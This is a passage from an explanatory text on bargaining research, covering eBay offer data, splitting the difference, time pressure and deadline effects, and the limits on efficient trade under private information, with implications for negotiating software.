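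People may also bargain unevenly because they don't add up the value of an offer. In *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (2011), Rosenfeld and Kraus compared records of more than 100 negotiations between people, over five or six issues, with a theory that the economist Reinhard Selten helped to develop. Under this theory, a person ranks several goals by urgency and sets a good-enough level for each. The person tries to reach that level on the most urgent goal before moving to the next, lowers any target that proves out of reach, and never works out how much of one goal is worth giving up for another.

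The overwhelming majority of people followed key parts of this theory. Rosenfeld and Kraus found the same when they asked nearly 70 people how they would solve two simpler problems, and when nearly 100 others wrote programs to solve those problems for them. The programmers could have used methods that find the best answer, but few did. Two advanced negotiating agents that the researchers tested with people also followed key parts of the theory. A program that negotiates for someone therefore won't necessarily use a better method than the human rule of thumb.

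The rule of thumb may not need replacing, either. A baker who ranks payment above delivery would hold firm on the payment date and, if the café objected, give way on the delivery time. This leads towards the trade that earns each side 80 points, and the baker doesn't have to calculate a score. The ranking helps less when giving up a little on the more urgent goal would gain a lot on the other. A baker who followed the rule so strictly that they refused to wait even one day for payment, whatever the café offered in return, would probably end up with a worse deal.

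### Millions of offers on eBay

People in laboratory studies bargain for small stakes with preferences assigned to them. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020) studied real bargaining over more than 25 million listings on the online marketplace eBay. The seller posts a price and invites offers. The buyer and seller negotiate only over price, and each can make up to three offers, with 48 hours to answer each one.

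Sellers accepted the buyer's first offer in about a third of these exchanges. In the 2018 version of the study, which covered listings from 2012 and 2013 priced at up to $1,000, sellers declined 40 percent of first offers and countered the other 27 percent. The average first offer was 61 percent of the list price. About 45 percent of exchanges ended in a deal, at an average of 73 percent of the list price.

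Some buyers whose first offers were accepted immediately probably overpaid. Still, a quick deal is often sensible, since bargaining is worth the trouble for a car but not for a baseball card. Sellers were more likely to accept first offers at once on cheap items, and buyers of the cheapest items more often skipped bargaining altogether. Backus and colleagues saw this as a sign that each round of bargaining takes a fixed amount of time and trouble.

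The longer exchanges looked rather orderly. On average, sellers came down and buyers went up in steps that stayed about the same size. In most of the groups that reached a deal, the final price was close to where the two lines of offers would have crossed if extended. Because these are averages over many people, one seller's erratic offers could cancel out another's. But the averages don't suggest that people in general start with a plan and then abandon it.

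Economic theory predicts that patient bargainers get better deals because they can hold out for a better offer. Backus and colleagues classed buyers as patient if they later chose the slowest shipping available. They compared what buyers paid with the same product's average price in listings without bargaining. For used goods, patient buyers paid less than other buyers by 7.2 percent of that average, or 5.7 percent after allowing for experience. For new goods there was no clear difference. People may choose slow shipping because they are thrifty rather than patient, and thrifty people might bargain harder anyway.

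Experience had a similar association with results. Buyers who had bargained more often on the site paid less for used goods, and experienced sellers generally got higher prices, though for used goods the association for sellers disappeared once the analysis included patience. Experienced buyers and sellers conceded less, and both sides usually conceded more to an experienced opponent. People may learn to bargain, which would make human error partly curable without software, or those who bargain badly may give up. Patience and experience together accounted for only about 0.1 percent of the variation in used-goods prices.

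### Splitting the difference

The most striking habit in the eBay data was meeting in the middle. Backus and colleagues described each offer by a weight, γ, defined as follows:

new offer = γ × the other side's last offer + (1 − γ) × one's own last offer

A γ of 0 means repeating one's own last offer, and a γ of 1 means giving in completely. If the van's seller has asked for 9,000 and the buyer has offered 6,000, a counteroffer of 7,500 has a γ of 0.5. About 7 percent of all offers split the difference almost exactly. Splitting the difference was the most common choice for a seller's first counteroffer, while buyers most often opened at half the list price.

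An offer to split the difference was also 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than the trend for nearby offers would predict. People were more likely to accept it than an offer slightly better for them. In *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining Theory and Widespread Evidence from the Field*, Keniston, Larsen and colleagues found the same preference in seven settings, including insurance claims, housing, rickshaw rides in India and international trade tariffs.

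It may be reasonable to reject an offer slightly better than the midpoint, even for someone who would have accepted the midpoint itself. A midpoint looks like a natural place to stop, so the recipient may expect no further movement. An offer just past the midpoint doesn't look final, so the recipient may hold out for more. Keniston and colleagues showed mathematically that splitting the difference can be part of an equilibrium between rational bargainers who don't know each other's limits. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, so a bargainer who expects others to split may have good reason to do so too.

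Splitting the difference can be the proposer's best choice even if it gives up some money. Suppose the van's seller thinks a counteroffer of 7,500, the midpoint, has a 60 percent chance of being accepted and one of 7,700 has a 50 percent chance, and that a refusal would end the talks. The expected surplus is 900 at the midpoint and 850 at the higher price. A program that ignored the custom and asked for 7,700 would look tougher but earn 50 less on average.

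Splitting the difference is fair only in a limited sense, since it divides the gap between two offers and not the surplus. If a seller who would accept 6,000 asks for 9,000, and a buyer who would pay 8,000 offers 6,000, the midpoint is 7,500. The seller gains 1,500 and the buyer 500. If the seller had asked for 9,600, the midpoint would have been 7,800, leaving the buyer only 200. An ambitious opening can therefore raise the final price without distorting anyone's judgement, because both sides expect to meet halfway. Some of what researchers measure as anchoring may come from this.

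A buyer can respond by opening lower, but then both sides are exaggerating and the midpoint may end up roughly where it started. A buyer loses by making a reasonable first offer to an unreasonable seller and then splitting the difference out of politeness. This is a costly error if the buyer has good evidence that the seller would take less. Without such evidence, splitting the difference at least closes the deal, which in the van sale saves a joint surplus of 2,000.

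### What a slow refusal gives away

A seller with a consistent plan would know in advance which offers to accept, and would take about as long to answer a good offer as a bad one. *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* (Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich, 2025) examined about a million of the eBay exchanges and found that sellers took longer over close decisions. The median time to accept fell from 2 hours for offers at 20 percent of the list price to 0.8 hours for offers at the full price. The median time to reject rose from 1.3 hours for the lowest offers to 1.8 hours for offers at 70 percent.

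A slow refusal therefore suggests that the offer was nearly good enough. Sellers who took longer to reject a buyer's first offer were more likely to accept that buyer's second, after controlling for the size of the second offer. eBay lets sellers set prices at which it automatically accepts or rejects offers, which would hide this signal, but 62 percent of sellers used neither setting.

Better offers might go to sellers who differ in some other way, so Cotet and colleagues also acted as buyers, sending 3,586 offers of varying size to 200 sellers of trading cards. Again, sellers accepted higher offers faster. The link between offer size and rejection speed was about as strong as in the older data, but it was statistically clear only when the researchers counted offers that sellers had let expire. In both datasets, the link was only about half as strong for rejections as for acceptances. That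 limits the harm, because a slow acceptance reveals reluctance only after the deal is done.

*Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023) had earlier found the same leak in a laboratory, where buyers took longer to reject offers when refusing meant giving up more surplus. In some conditions, people manipulated their timing to hide this. Buyers on eBay didn't exploit the leak. They were less likely to make a second offer after a slow refusal, even though that was when it had the best chance of success. *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining* (Fong and Waisman, 2025) found in millions of eBay negotiations that delay by either side makes the other less likely to continue with a counteroffer. A hesitant seller may therefore lose more by driving the buyer away than by revealing a limit.

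It is reasonable to think hard about a close decision, and Cotet and colleagues found that sellers considered sensible things, such as how many people were watching the item and how long it had gone unsold. Their mistake, if they made one, was letting the other side see how long they took to decide. A program can easily avoid this by sending every reply after the same delay, even if it doesn't bargain well.

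### Firmness and anger

How quickly a negotiator concedes is separate from how consistently they do so. A buyer who raises each offer by 50 is consistent but may still be too stubborn. Filzmoser and Vetschera summarised earlier experiments in which high openings followed by small concessions made agreement slower and less likely, while modest openings followed by large concessions brought quick agreements on worse terms for the person conceding. Once the researchers allowed for the risk of impasse, people who took a middle course did best.

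Filzmoser and Vetschera classified the steps in negotiations held on Inspire, the web-based system whose users often declined to improve inefficient deals. The exercise had four issues and 180 possible offers. Agreement was less likely when negotiators insisted on the same terms, and the agreements they did reach were no more efficient. Agreement was much more likely when they traded one issue against another. The researchers could not assign people to insist or to trade, so some people may have insisted because their partner was difficult.

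On eBay, too, stubborn sellers often ended up without a sale. In exchanges that ended with the seller's answer to the buyer's second offer, sellers who accepted had lowered their price by an average of $13.37 in their counteroffer, while sellers who refused had lowered it by only $5.64. The buyers who were refused had conceded more than those who were accepted. But the failed exchanges also involved more expensive items and a wider initial gap between the offers, so some of them may have had no price that both sides would accept. A seller whose limit was close to the list price was right not to move.

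Anger often works as a form of firmness. Across 64 studies of emotion in bargaining, people generally conceded more to counterparts who expressed negative emotions, but trusted them less. The studies suggest that people partly treat anger as information about how close the other side is to its limit, so conceding to an angry counterpart can be partly a response to value. If the van's seller gets angry at an offer of 6,100, the buyer may reasonably suspect that the seller's limit isn't far below. Similarly, participants in Pietroni and colleagues' experiment used their counterpart's emotions to guess which issues it cared about.

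The inference fails when the seller is faking anger. A buyer who concedes 500 to every angry seller encourages sellers to act angry. A program that ignores tone would save that money, but it would also miss the seller who really is about to walk away. The lost trust may matter more than the money or the missed deal, at least for people who expect to deal with each other again. A one-off experiment can show that a buyer trusts an angry seller less, but not whether the buyer would take the next order elsewhere.

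## Time pressure and deadlines

How firmly a bargainer should hold out depends partly on how much time is left. Giving way under time pressure is sometimes the right choice, even though it sounds like a weakness that software would avoid. In some experiments, people did badly because they failed to give way.

### Little time, a near deadline and costly delay

Researchers use "time pressure" for three conditions that can occur separately: little time in total, a deadline that is close, and a cost for each period of delay. To see how they differ, suppose the van's buyer, who would pay up to 8,000, is offering 7,000 and the seller is asking 7,500.

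A short negotiation mainly limits what each side can find out and think through. If two negotiators have only five minutes in total, they can exchange few offers and learn little about each other, so they have to rely on first impressions and on habits such as splitting the difference.

A near deadline changes what a refusal costs. Suppose the seller will keep the asking price open until closing time. At noon the buyer risks little by insisting on 7,000, because 7,500 will still be available later. One minute before closing, a refusal may mean impasse. Accepting then brings a surplus of 500, while insisting brings 1,000 if the seller gives way and nothing otherwise. Insisting is worthwhile only if

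chance that the other side gives way > surplus from accepting ÷ surplus from one's own demand

which here is 50 percent. A buyer who is firm at noon and yields at the last minute may have followed the same plan all day.

Delay can also cost money when there is no deadline. If the buyer spends 50 a day hiring another van, it makes sense to pay up to 50 more to settle today rather than tomorrow. But no deal will recover the hire charges already paid, so a buyer who raises an offer only because the talks have taken a week is making an error.

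*When Waiting Pays*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, describes three studies in which the time buyers had already spent may have swayed them. Participants, including more than 400 American adults online, bargained over everyday products such as mugs and USB drives. An unexpected delay consistently made them more likely to buy, and a delay of 90 seconds sometimes raised the price. One of the researchers, Desai, suggested that customers who have invested time and effort see the deal differently. However, some buyers may have feared further delays or taken the pause as a sign that the seller was reluctant, which would be better reasons to pay more.

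### Experiments in which pressure brought agreement

For a long time, most of the evidence suggested that time pressure makes people more accommodating. Druckman (1993), in *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation*, pooled bargaining experiments in which researchers had either set a deadline or penalized people for taking time. In every experiment, people under more pressure yielded more, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.54. The strongest result came from an experiment that compared a 45-second limit with a 90-second one. One of the two weakest came from a 30-minute negotiation in which people lost points for every minute.

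People under pressure also settled faster, with an average correlation of 0.43. This is weaker evidence of willingness to concede, because a deadline shortens talks automatically. If the limit is ten minutes, nobody can take 12 to agree. Druckman noted a related problem in an experiment limited to 12 rounds, where the researchers recorded every pair that failed to agree as having taken 13.

Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne (1998), in *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation*, combined experiments on several forms of time pressure and found that high pressure led to more concessions, cooperation and agreements than low pressure. The effect on how people bargained was stronger when the deadline was close and when the negotiation was simple, and weaker against a tough, inflexible opponent. Pressure also increased cooperation less when people had incentives to perform well.

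### Ninety seconds to divide a salary budget

An experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey, in 2014 and 2015, produced nearly the opposite result. In pairs, 360 students bargained as the heads of two departments sharing a salary budget. Each student first took a 50-question general-knowledge quiz and then learned which of the pair had done better. According to the instructions, management used to divide a budget of 21,000 points by performance, giving 14,000 to the better performer and 7,000 to the other. A die roll then set the new budget at either 15,000 or 27,000.

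This gave the students two competing ideas of fairness. The quiz winner could appeal to precedent and ask for two-thirds. The loser could answer that the quiz had no effect on the size of the budget, so the pair should split it equally. They bargained anonymously on screen, sending offers and messages in any order. A pair that failed to agree got nothing. The points were worth money, and the average student earned enough for about a week of lunches in the student cafeteria.

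| Time allowed | Pairs | Pairs that failed to agree | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89 | 4 | 4.5% |
| 90 seconds | 70 | 22 | 31.4% |
| 45 seconds | 21 | 8 | 38.1% |

Any division of the budget would have left both students better off than no deal, so each failure wasted the whole sum. The shorter limit had little effect on how the successful pairs divided the money. The quiz winner received an average of 59 percent with ten minutes and 60 percent with 90 seconds. Students in the 90-second condition still had time to bargain, with pairs exchanging about five offers on average, compared with 11.5 in ten minutes.

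Pairs that still had no agreement with five seconds left were more likely to reach one if they had been given ten minutes to bargain rather than 90 seconds. In the ten-minute condition, 26 of 30 such pairs (87 percent) reached a deal, compared with 24 of 46 (52 percent) in the 90-second condition.

Many of the students who held out probably overestimated how likely the other was to yield. Suppose a quiz winner is asking for 18,000 of the 27,000 points and the loser is offering an equal split. The winner can take 13,500 now, so holding out for 18,000 is worthwhile only if the loser is more than 75 percent likely to give way. When the offers are closer together, that chance must be even higher. A winner who could have 14,000 and holds out for 16,000 needs a chance above 87.5 percent. Yet barely half of the late pairs reached any agreement. Some students, though, may have preferred nothing to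 an unfair share, and others may have clicked too late.

### Why the results differ

One likely reason for the failures at Bilkent is that the first offers were far apart. Quiz winners first asked for 69 percent of the budget on average, while losers first offered them 50 percent. Students who reached agreement conceded about as much in total under both limits, so those with 90 seconds had to make their concessions much faster. The shorter limit also seemed to do more harm to pairs who started further apart, but the evidence for this was inconclusive.

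The effect of time pressure also depends on negotiators' goals. Peter Carnevale and Edward Lawler (1986) encouraged some negotiators to care only about their own result and others to care about both sides' results. Time pressure led to impasses and poor outcomes only in the first group. *Tik tok tactics*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, similarly warns that time pressure often amplifies the motives people already have. At Bilkent, where each student already had a reason to think the larger claim was fair, time pressure may have amplified a dispute.

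People who negotiate for others can react differently to time pressure from those who negotiate for themselves. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* (Mosterd and Rutte, 2000) used a game with the payoffs of "chicken", in which each side wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does. Time pressure made people less competitive and brought more agreements when they bargained only for themselves, but it made them more competitive and led to more impasses when they had to answer to constituents. A union negotiator who concedes at the last minute, for example, still has to explain the concession to the members.

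Payment and complexity explain less. The Bilkent students bargained for money, which might have made them less cooperative, but so did the people in Druckman's strongest study of yielding. Dividing one budget is also a simple task, and Stuhlmacher and colleagues found that time pressure had its strongest effect on concessions in simple negotiations. Complexity matters more for the quality of agreements. If the bakery and café have 90 seconds to settle both payment and delivery, they can easily agree by splitting each issue. The agreement rate will be high, but the pair will miss the trade worth another 60 points.

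In *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (2003), De Dreu ran two studies of how time pressure affects negotiators. It increased their need for closure, the wish to reach a definite answer and stop thinking. In the first study, negotiators under high pressure relied more on stereotypes about their opponent. In the second, they were less likely to correct a mistaken fixed-pie belief while negotiating, and so reached agreements that made less use of possible trades. In Thompson and Hastie's studies, most of the negotiators who corrected that belief needed a few minutes to do so, so a very short negotiation may end before most people can.

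Using a mental shortcut isn't necessarily an error when time is short, because a rough answer may be better than none. Abramson, who had taught and practised dispute resolution for more than three decades, was surprised to find few studies of what negotiators should do under time pressure. Abramson called choosing a good shortcut an advanced skill, because it requires knowing how to negotiate without one.

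Extra time can also make agreement harder. Harinck and De Dreu, in *Negotiating interests or values and reaching integrative agreements* (2004), found that people got stuck early more often when time pressure was low. They had put little effort into finding trades at first, and getting stuck prompted them to try harder. With less time, they might have been unable to recover. Alberti, Fischer and colleagues (2017) found more disagreement when bargainers had a longer horizon, because they made smaller concessions. A moderate limit may therefore work better than a very short or very long one, but the best length probably depends on how far apart the two sides begin and how much they need to learn.

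### Hurried refusals

In the take-it-or-leave-it ultimatum game, time pressure can make people more likely to reject offers. Sutter, Kocher and Strauss (2003) found that hurried responders rejected about 60 percent of offers, compared with 20 percent without time pressure. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how generous the offers were.

Refusals depended heavily on the time limit, so some people may have refused by reflex rather than from a settled view about fairness, and would have accepted after a moment's thought. The difference also disappeared when participants played the game repeatedly, which suggests that they learned to handle the time limit. The Bilkent students bargained only once, and their failure rate might also have fallen with practice.

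Proposers seem to react to time pressure less than responders do. Cappelletti, Güth and Ploner (2011) found that hurried proposers offered slightly more, but the difference was statistically significant only when the sum to divide was larger. A higher offer could be a careless concession, or just as easily a sensible precaution if hurried responders are more likely to refuse.

### Why agreements come at the last minute

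Agreements tend to bunch just before a deadline, a pattern called the deadline effect. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) found it in bargaining experiments, where it appeared more reliably than other features of the outcome. In an experiment at Bilkent University, 41 percent of the agreements in the ten-minute condition came in the last minute, and 73 percent of those in the 90-second condition came in the last nine seconds. In a sample of American civil cases, 70 percent settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 percent on the day of the trial.

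Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003) showed in *Bargaining under a deadline* that waiting can be a profitable strategy, though such figures can make it look like procrastination. In their experiment, a proposer and a responder divided 25 tokens worth five cents each. If the responder rejected an offer, the proposer could either raise it by at least one token or end the game, leaving both with nothing. The proposer always had to keep at least one token.

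Suppose both players care only about money. Without a deadline, the responder can keep refusing, because the proposer would rather add a token than end up with nothing, so the responder should get 24 tokens. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until there is no time for another offer and then propose a single token, which the responder should accept because the alternative is zero.

Gneezy and colleagues had 96 people play 25 games each, with changing partners. They reported how many tokens responders accepted on average and how many games ended in agreement. Combining these two figures, with failed games counted as zero, gives each side's average result per game.

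| Time limit | Games ending in agreement | Proposer's tokens per game | Responder's tokens per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 10.2 | 11.7 |
| 3 minutes | 80% | 10.8 | 9.2 |
| 1 minute | 78% | 11.3 | 8.2 |

The results were far less extreme than the theory predicts, but in the same direction. Even after allowing for the extra failures, proposers earned about one more token per game under the one-minute deadline. Responders earned over three fewer, so the pair lost more than two in total.

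Proposers also seem to have delayed on purpose. Those with a three-minute deadline made their last offer about a minute later than those with no deadline, who showed that the task could be finished sooner. Responders usually accepted within a few seconds of that last offer, so they weren't causing the delay.

Gneezy and colleagues then added a second responder, whom the proposer could turn to if talks with the first broke down. Nearly every game now ended in agreement. The average accepted offer was 10.6 tokens without a deadline and 8.45 with a three-minute one. Over the 25 games with a deadline, agreements came later and accepted offers got smaller, as one would expect if proposers were learning that waiting got them better terms.

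People also wait less when delay shrinks the sum they are bargaining over. Güth, Levati and Maciejovsky tested how robust the deadline effect is over several periods of bargaining in *Deadline Effects in Sequential Bargaining*. Agreements came earlier when the sum shrank with each period or when the players took turns in the two roles. The response to a shrinking sum suggests that people don't delay merely because they are disorganised.

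Waiting is therefore not always an error, at least for a bargainer who can make the last offer. It becomes riskier when both sides can wait, as at Bilkent, because each may expect the other to give in. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the chance of agreement in the final seconds, which was much higher for pairs given ten minutes than for pairs given 90 seconds. With more time, each student may have learned how much the other would concede, so that one of them was ready to accept as time ran out.

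### Deadlines that people keep secret

Suppose someone buying a van has to catch a train at five o'clock and can't come back. The deadline limits the seller too, because the seller loses the sale if the buyer leaves without the van. Many buyers would still hide the deadline, fearing that the seller would use it against them.

In *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*, Moore (2004) studied how people expect a deadline to affect a negotiation. According to *Famous Negotiations Cases*, published by Harvard's Program on Negotiation, even experienced negotiators mistakenly predicted that a shared deadline would hurt them and help the other side. They noticed the pressure on themselves and overlooked the same pressure on their opponent.

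Hiding a deadline can lead to the poor deal that the negotiator hoped to avoid by hiding it. A buyer with a train to catch concedes quickly, while a seller who doesn't know about the train sees no reason to hurry. If the buyer reveals the deadline and the seller believes it, both have a reason to hurry. But the seller may suspect a bluff, and a seller with another buyer waiting loses less if the first one leaves.

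A shared deadline can affect the two sides differently. In the 1998–99 dispute over players' pay and conditions in American basketball, the team owners announced that they would cancel the rest of the season unless there was a deal by January 7. The two sides reached one on January 6, after six months of talks, on terms that strongly favoured the owners. The deadline would have achieved little if the owners had kept it private. But the owners may have been better able than the players to survive a cancelled season, in which case they might have won good terms without the deadline.

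A later paper, *Myopic perception of having a deadline in negotiations*, casts some doubt on how strong the misperception is. In its first study, the misperception disappeared when participants rated a deadline's general influence before estimating the price, instead of afterwards. In the second, the researchers encouraged or discouraged the mistaken belief before pairs bargained under a tight deadline, and the belief had no effect on impasse rates or final prices. The belief may therefore do little harm once both sides know about the deadline, though it could still persuade someone to keep a deadline secret.

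Gino and Moore tested disclosure directly in *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* and found that negotiators did better when they revealed their deadlines, whether or not they had good alternatives to a deal. This evidence needs independent confirmation because researchers have alleged that some of Gino's other papers contain fabricated data, which Gino denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record who handled the data in their joint work, Moore states that Gino conducted their 2008 study on revealing deadlines and collected and analysed its data.

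### What faster computation could remove

Software's speed would help most with the problems caused by having little total time. A program can compare thousands of possible contracts in 90 seconds, and it need not rely on stereotypes when time is short. It can also accept an offer in the last second without losing time finding the button. A human counterpart would still need time to read and think.

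Fast calculation can't replace missing information. If the café has made two offers, the bakery's program has only those two from which to guess the café's priorities, however quickly it analyses them. Two programs can exchange many more offers than two people in the same time, but each side may have reason to make offers that reveal little about its priorities.

The incentive to wait would remain even if both sides calculated perfectly. In one game-theoretic model, two rational agents must divide a sum, and each has a private deadline. In equilibrium, neither agrees to any real division before the earlier deadline, when the agent who has run out of time concedes everything. An earlier offer would suggest that its maker was short of time, so the other agent would do better to keep waiting. In another model, with private information and one common deadline, some deals happen earlier and a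 burst of them comes at the end. Faster agents might move the last offer from the final five seconds to the final millisecond. Many programs concede on a schedule tied to the deadline, which can avoid some of this waiting but may also let an opponent predict the next concession.

A program could easily ignore time already spent, since it counts past delays only if its designers include them in the calculation. Future delays are harder to handle because their cost falls on the principal. A program that can wait all week will serve the van's buyer badly if nobody has included the 50 a day for the hired van in its calculation.

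## Deals that fail although both sides could gain

Two people can bargain without making a mistake and still miss a deal that would have helped both, as happened when the van's seller reasonably held out for 9,900. Measuring how badly people bargain therefore requires comparing the number of deals they lose with the number perfect bargainers would have lost. Economists can calculate the second number for simple cases, and there is an estimate for wholesale used cars based on real negotiations.

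### Failures that somebody wanted

In *Negotiation Impasses*, Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022) asked people about their most recent negotiation, and 29 percent said it had ended without agreement. Asked about their most recent failed negotiation, respondents thought that both sides had wanted the impasse in 17 percent of cases, one side in 39 percent and neither in 44 percent. This split is rough because respondents could only guess what the other side wanted.

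A party can prefer an impasse even when the terms on offer look profitable. A supplier might refuse one customer a discount because other customers would hear of it and ask for the same. The cost of those later discounts makes the supplier's reservation value higher than it looks, and there may be no bargaining zone. An observer who knew only the supplier's production costs would wrongly conclude that the two sides had missed a deal that would have benefited both.

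Classroom exercises, which researchers also use as experiments, are a poor guide to how often people fail to agree. Schweinsberg and colleagues searched the texts of more than 175 exercises and found 3,055 words suggesting agreement and 232 suggesting impasse. Many exercises also have wider bargaining zones than real sales of cars or houses. Some people make the opposite error and accept a deal worse than their alternatives, perhaps because they value agreement for its own sake. Correcting that error would cause more impasses but leave those people better off.

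### Why no set of rules closes every worthwhile deal

Bargainers who hide their limits risk losing the deal, and bargainers who reveal them risk a bad price. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure fully solves this problem. Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object, and it assumes that:

- Each side knows its own reservation value but not the other's. It knows only the range the other's value comes from and how likely each part of that range is. The two values are independent, and no part of either range is impossible.
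- The two ranges overlap, so a bargaining zone may or may not exist.
- Both sides care only about their expected gain, measured in money.
- Either side can stay out if it expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider adds money to the deal.
- Each side plays its best strategy given what the other does.

Under these conditions, no set of rules produces a sale in every case where the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

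The theorem covers haggling, sealed bids and every other procedure because of an argument called the revelation principle. Any procedure can be replaced by a neutral coordinator who asks both sides for their limits in confidence, works out how each would have bargained, and imposes the result. If a buyer could gain by lying to the coordinator, the buyer could also have gained by bargaining differently, and so wasn't using the best strategy in the original procedure. The proof therefore only has to consider rules under which both sides tell a coordinator the truth.

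In the van example, getting both sides to report their limits honestly costs more than the sale creates. Suppose the coordinator wants a sale whenever the buyer's limit is above the seller's. If the price rises with the limit the buyer reports, the buyer will report a low one. To prevent this, the coordinator can charge the buyer the lowest limit that would still have secured the van, which is the seller's 6,000. By the same logic, the seller has to receive the buyer's 8,000. Each side then gains 2,000, but the sale creates only 2,000 in total, so somebody else has to supply the other 2,000. The coordinator could try to recover the money by charging both sides a fee to take part, but a buyer with a low limit expects to gain almost nothing and would stay away.

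The theorem applies only when its assumptions hold. If everyone knows that the seller's limit is below 7,000 and the buyer's is above it, they can trade at 7,000. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give a case where only a few values are possible. The seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with even odds. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile sale. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, relaxed the assumption about how people value money and found that fully efficient trade is sometimes possible.

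### Values spread evenly from 0 to 1

The theorem implies that some worthwhile deals must fail, but does not determine how many. In the standard example, the seller's value, s, and the buyer's value, b, are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A sale is worthwhile if b is greater than s, which is true half the time.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that any workable rule must then satisfy

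2 ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (b − s − 1/2) p(s, b) ds db ≥ 0

where p(s, b) is the probability that a pair with those values trades. This means that the average gap between b and s, among pairs that trade, must be at least 1/2. If every worthwhile pair traded, the average gap would be only 1/3, so some pairs have to go without. Giving up the pairs with the smallest gaps costs the least. If only pairs with a gap of at least c trade, the average gap is (1 + 2c)/3, which reaches 1/2 when c is 1/4. The best feasible rule therefore allows a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

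Four integrals show what this costs. The first two give the share of all pairs for whom a sale is worthwhile, and the share who trade under the rule:

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>b</sup> ds db = 1/2

∫<sub>1/4</sub><sup>1</sup> ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>b−1/4</sup> ds db = 9/32

Dividing the second by the first, 9/16 of worthwhile sales go through and 7/16, or about 44 percent, fail. The other two give the expected joint surplus, first with every worthwhile sale and then under the rule:

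∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>b</sup> (b − s) ds db = 1/6

∫<sub>1/4</sub><sup>1</sup> ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>b−1/4</sup> (b − s) ds db = 9/64

The rule keeps 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84 percent. It prevents many sales but loses a much smaller share of the gains, because those sales would have benefited the two sides least.

A simple game can reach this limit. Both sides write down a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which a seller who values the item at s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer who values it at b bids 2b/3 + 1/12, so they trade only if b exceeds s by at least 1/4.

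Suppose the van's owner and buyer play this game, each knowing only that the other's limit is somewhere between 0 and 10,000. The seller, whose limit is 6,000, asks for 6,500. The buyer, whose limit is 8,000, bids about 6,167. They don't trade, and together they lose a surplus of 2,000. If the seller had honestly asked for 6,000, this buyer would have bought the van. But averaged over all the buyers the seller might have met, the seller would have earned a quarter less by asking for 6,000 than by asking for 6,500, because the lower asking price would have reduced the price in sales that would have happened either way.

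### Used-car dealers against the limit

Values in a real market may not be spread evenly, so the loss could be much larger or smaller. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that private information need not eliminate more than half of the possible gains if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value.

In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Larsen (2020) measured the loss using about 265,000 attempts to sell cars at American wholesale auctions between 2007 and 2010. The buyers were used-car dealers, and the sellers were other dealers or large owners such as banks and rental companies. Each seller set a secret minimum price before the auction. If the highest bid was lower, the auction house usually telephoned the seller, who could accept the bid, walk away or make a counteroffer. If the seller made a counteroffer, the two sides took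 turns responding. About 35 percent of these negotiations failed.

Nobody in the data states their true limit, so Larsen had to infer limits from what people did. In a rising auction, a dealer should keep bidding until the price passes their limit, so the bidding stops at about the runner-up's limit. Larsen could infer the distribution of buyers' limits from many such prices and the number of bidders.

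For sellers, the method gives only a range. Suppose 100 sellers of similar cars all face a high bid of $6,000, and 60 accept, 30 make a counteroffer and 10 walk away. The 60 who accept must have limits of $6,000 or less, and the 10 who walk away must have limits of $6,000 or more. The 30 who make a counteroffer could have limits above or below $6,000, so between 60 and 90 percent of sellers have limits of at most $6,000.

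These inferences assume that buyers' and sellers' limits are unrelated after accounting for what everyone can see about the car. They also assume that nobody accepts a price worse than their limit or walks away from a better one. If an angry seller walked away from a good price, the method would overestimate that seller's limit and fail to count the deal as a loss. Such errors would make the estimated loss too small.

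The table shows Larsen's estimates for cars that dealers sold, in dollars per negotiation. The ranges come from the uncertainty about sellers' limits.

| Rule | Joint surplus | Buyer's surplus | Seller's surplus | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile sale | 2,442–5,045 | – | – | 82–87% |
| Best feasible rule | 2,397–5,029 | 553–701 | 1,844–4,328 | 70–83% |
| Seller makes one final offer | 2,344–4,999 | 474–649 | 1,870–4,349 | 63–80% |
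| Actual bargaining | 1,993–3,933 | 822–845 | 1,171–3,088 | 65% |

Even the best feasible rule loses between $9 and $59 of the possible gains, or at most about 2.4 percent. This is much less than the 16 percent in the standard example because most sellers' limits were well below most buyers' limits. Actual bargaining lost a further $377 to $1,123.

Across both kinds of seller, 17 to 24 percent of negotiating pairs failed to trade although both could have gained, and the market lost 12 to 23 percent of the possible gains. In at least about half of the failed negotiations, there was a price at which both sides would have gained.

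Larsen offers three possible explanations for this shortfall, none of which requires the dealers to have made a mistake. Bargaining with private information on both sides has many equilibria, some of them very wasteful, and the dealers may have settled into a bad one. Taking turns to make offers may also be wasteful however well people play. The best feasible rule may be impractical, because it requires everyone to know how both sides' limits are distributed and to understand that being honest is in their interest. Larsen adds that all three explanations stem from private information, so the $9 to $59 understates its cost in practice.

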